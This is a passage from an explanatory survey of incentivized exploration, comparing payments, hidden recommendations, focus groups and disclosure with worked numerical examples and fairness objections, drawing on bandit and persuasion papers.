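With n observations, the error is about 1/√n per arrival, or T/√n in total over T arrivals, whether the company bought the observations or got them from focus groups. Buying them costs the company up to about n dollars, while using focus groups causes their members up to about n units of loss from bad meals. A company that cared equally about a dollar and a unit of loss would choose its budget B to minimise B + T/√B. The best budget is then (T/2)^(2/3), or about $6,300 for a million arrivals.

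A company that cares less about money can reduce its regret to √T by spending more. A platform can't do the same by adding focus groups, because more people would then choose with little information.

Paying for tries can keep both regret and payments near √T even in the worst case. A try costs only the difference between two past averages, which tends to be small when the options are hard to tell apart, whereas a record in this example costs 1 however little the company learns from it.

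### Paying agent 2 in the running example

In the running example, option 1 pays r, a random number between 0 and 1, and option 2 pays 0.4 on average. Suppose everyone sees all results. After agent 1 has taken option 1, agent 2 tries option 2 without payment if r is below 0.4. Otherwise the principal must pay r − 0.4. The average payment is

∫ (r − 0.4) dr, with r running from 0.4 to 1, = 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

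Both rewards are then known after two agents. Agent 2 gets 0.4 from option 2 and 0.18 from the principal, for a total of 0.58. Agent 2 gets the same total under full disclosure without payments, by taking whichever of r and 0.4 is higher.

The principal could also hide r and offer agent 2 a flat payment to try option 2. Agent 2 then expects 0.5 from option 1 and 0.4 from option 2, so a payment of 0.1 is enough. The four arrangements compare as follows:

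| | Full disclosure | Results public, agent 2 paid | Recommendations only | Results hidden, agent 2 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2, including payment | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0.628 | 0.7 | 0.592 | 0.7 |
| Each later agent | 0.628 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Principal's average payment | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total regret for a million agents | 72,000 | 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.5 |

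Recommendations save the principal 0.18 compared with paying agent 2 in public, but almost all of this saving is a transfer from two early agents. Agent 2 loses 0.08 and agent 3 loses 0.108, for a total of 0.188. The extra 0.008 is the loss from sometimes finishing one agent later.

For everyone after agent 3, the choice makes no difference.

### Two options that differ by 0.1

With a gap of 0.1 and a million agents, Wang and Huang's bound on compensation is about 2,200, while the two-level rate, T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), is about 24,000. These figures do not show that paying people is eleven times cheaper.

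The 2,200 is money, and the same payment rule also has a regret bound of about 1,100. The 24,000 is lost reward, and it leaves out the constants and doesn't account for the gap. If the platform sets up 24,000 groups of four, the 96,000 members can lose at most 0.1 each, or 9,600 in total. Diners who follow past averages would lose almost nothing after that.

If the platform knew the gap, about 1,400 groups would be enough, and their members would lose at most about 550 in total. Much of the difference between 2,200 and 24,000 therefore comes from having to fix the number of groups in advance.

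When the population grows to a billion agents, the compensation bound rises to only 3,300, while the two-level rate rises to 2.7 million.

Payments look much less attractive if the gap is tiny. With a gap of 0.001 and a million agents, the total loss can't exceed 1,000 even if everyone takes the worse option, but the compensation guarantee that doesn't depend on the gap still allows payments of up to about 15,000.

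### Paying only for the first tries

Recommendations work well once the principal has some data, but getting the first data can take a very long time if agents have strong beliefs. Sellke suggests buying the initial samples and then switching to Thompson sampling. The principal buys a fixed number of samples, so its total payment doesn't grow with T. Earlier payment schemes for options with shared features needed total payments of order √T, although their assumptions differ.

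"Fixed" could still mean unaffordable, so it is worth working out an example. Take the two restaurants from earlier, which people expect to please 60% and 40% of diners. The principal collects n reviews of each and keeps them hidden. It has to pay 0.2 for each try of the second restaurant, and nothing for the first. If beliefs and average ratings follow bell curves, diners should follow Thompson sampling's recommendations once

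n/(M + n) ≥ z × Q(z)/φ(z).

Here M is the number of reviews that each belief is worth, and z is the expected difference of 0.2 divided by the standard deviation of people's belief about that difference. The height of the standard bell curve at z is φ(z), and Q(z) is the area beyond z. This gives:

| Standard deviation of each belief | Fewest agents needed for one sure try without payment | Tries to buy | Total payment |
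|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41 | 75 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 4,100 | 920 | 180 |
| 0.025 | 4.4 billion | 13,000 | 2,600 |

In the last row, recommendations alone are hopeless, but a mixed design costs 2,600 and needs 26,000 agents for its initial phase. In the first row, the principal might not need to pay agents.

Sellke and Slivkins's general theorem requires far more data. For the middle row, their formula gives about 2.5 billion samples of each option, times a constant they don't calculate. The theorem holds for any independent beliefs, so it can't use the exact shape of these.

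Payment could also help when options share features, another case in which the initial phase can be exponentially long. Schiffer and Sellke agree that payments can avoid this in some applications, but note that regulation and ethics may rule them out. For instance, a hospital may not be allowed to pay patients to try the treatment that looks worse.

### Payment and information in one model

Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality*, study a principal that can use both payment and disclosure on one agent. The principal commits to a recommendation policy and to a payment for following each recommendation. Dughmi et al. observe that the agent will follow any policy if each payment covers what the agent expects to lose by following the recommendation instead of taking its best alternative.

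In the running example, hiding r reduces the payment from 0.18 to 0.1. If agent 2 knows r, the principal has to pay extra when r is high but gets nothing back when r is below 0.4. If agent 2 knows nothing about r, the high and low values average out. The payment must then be the same for every r, or agent 2 could work out r from the offer.

The payment of 0.1 reduces total regret by only 0.008 compared with recommendations alone. It mainly gives agent 3 another 0.108. A principal that cares only about total reward would have little reason to pay it.

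Dughmi and colleagues also find the best policy when there are two options and the principal can charge for advice as well as pay agents to follow it. The policy recommends the option with the higher sum of the principal's payoff and twice the agent's reward. The agent's reward counts twice because better advice makes following it more attractive and also makes doing the opposite less attractive. Their model has only one round of advice, so the principal's payoff has to include the value of exploration to later agents.

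Payments can also make recommendations more believable. In the running example, the principal is tempted to break its rule and send agent 2 to option 2 even if r is above 0.8. This would raise the combined reward of agents 2 and 3 by 0.4(1 − r), which is less than 0.08. Suppose the principal promises agent 2 a payment of 0.08 if they follow a recommendation of option 2 and r turns out to be above 0.8. If the principal counts this payment as a cost, it no longer gains by breaking the rule, and it never has to pay if it keeps to the rule.

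*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) analyses promises of this kind, such as a shop's promise to refund a defective product. The adviser can commit to payments but not to a disclosure policy. It publicly commits to a lottery over payment contracts, and only the adviser sees which contract is drawn. Geffner proves that the adviser can then do exactly as well as one that commits to a disclosure policy and pays people to follow its advice, as in Dughmi and colleagues' model with no charges.

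This would solve part of the trust problem, but somebody has to verify r afterwards, which could leak the hidden history. Geffner's model also has only one round of advice. And if both sides can make promises at the same time, total welfare can be lower than in any equilibrium without promises.

### Objections to payment

Inflated ratings are a particular problem for the mixed design, because all its early reviews of the worse-looking option come from paid reviewers. In the restaurant example, if payment raised ratings by 0.2 and the true averages were 0.6 and 0.4, the two restaurants would look equally good. Thompson sampling would keep sending people to the worse one until unpaid reviews had pulled its average down. This is less of a problem when the principal can measure the outcome directly, as a navigation app measures driving times.

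Payment also requires a source of money. In the running example, three later agents together gain more from the exploration than the 0.18 it costs. But the principal can't spend their gain unless it can charge them, and a free review site may have no way to do so. Li and Duan (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, choose mechanisms without money because these are easier to implement than pricing.

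Payment also attracts the people who need money most. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit of reward to half the agents and 0.5 to the other half. Getting agent 2 to explore then costs 0.18 on average if the agent is from the first half and 0.36 if from the second. A principal with a small budget would rather wait for someone from the first half. Paying whoever comes next costs 0.27 on average and spreads the exploration evenly between the two halves. Even this doesn't reach everyone, because the model of Han and colleagues allows for people who place no value on money.

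The reply is that people who accept are better off by their own estimate. This is a good answer for restaurants, where the worst outcome is usually a bad meal, but a weaker one when an option could do lasting harm that people find hard to judge.

### Objections to withholding results

With hidden recommendations, some early agents get advice that the principal knows is bad for them. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) write that users could naturally see this as "a betrayal of trust". They propose guaranteeing that each agent's expected reward, given everything the principal knows, is at least that of the option the agent would have taken without advice.

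This guarantee can greatly increase regret. In the running example, the principal can explore option 2 under it only if r is at most 0.4. That is when people would try option 2 under full disclosure anyway, so regret for a million agents goes back up to 72,000.

The guarantee allows more exploration when there are more options. In an example from the paper, three options pay whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10, so they average 15, 10 and 5. If the first option turns out to pay 8, the principal can't send someone to the third with certainty, but it can send them to the second with probability 0.6 and to the third with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If the second then turns out to pay 20, the principal can recommend the third 80% of the time. But if the first option pays more than 10, which happens about 65% of the time, no exploration is possible.

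Sellke's weaker standard requires only that agents do as well on average as they would have done on their own, and agent 2 does. The disagreement is about whether to judge by what the agent knew or by what the principal knew. Agent 2 has no grounds for complaint given what they knew beforehand, but if r was 0.7, the principal knowingly sent them to an option worth 0.4.

Paying agent 2 in public satisfies both standards, because the agent gets r − 0.4 on top of an option worth 0.4. The flat payment of 0.1 satisfies only Sellke's standard. This seems to be the best argument for spending the extra 0.08.

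Focus groups don't send anyone to an option they think is worse, but their members choose with little evidence. In the earlier example with restaurants that please 60% and 65% of diners, group members lose about 0.037 on average, while the average loss under full disclosure could be as low as 0.017. Immorlica and colleagues reply that full disclosure is an unfair comparison because it leads to such poor learning, and that people would probably prefer a selection of real reviews to a recommendation with no evidence.

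Hidden results can also leak. If agent 2 finds out that r is 0.7, they will ignore a recommendation of option 2 and turn down the flat payment of 0.1. The policy of Chakarov and colleagues still works when half the agents privately know the history, but only if the other half know nothing. Public results can't leak, but the principal can still get the payment wrong if agent 2 has heard something bad about option 2 from a friend, because it no longer knows how much agent 2 needs.

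Hiding results can also fail when people get in each other's way. Li and Duan study drivers who share traffic reports but slow each other down. They measure a policy by the ratio of its total cost to the lowest possible cost. If drivers see the reports and choose selfishly, this ratio can exceed 2. The ratio has no upper limit under existing methods that hide information or give fixed recommendations. Their method hides everything from one group of drivers and gives the others randomised recommendations. This keeps the ratio below 5/4, which is the best guarantee possible without payments.

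A platform can also withhold information as a penalty. Li and Duan (2023), in *Incentivizing Social Information Sharing Through Routing Games*, propose two ways to get drivers to take different routes and share what they find. The first uses no money and gives uncooperative drivers less access to the shared information. The second, for platforms that can bill their users, charges or rewards drivers according to the route they take.
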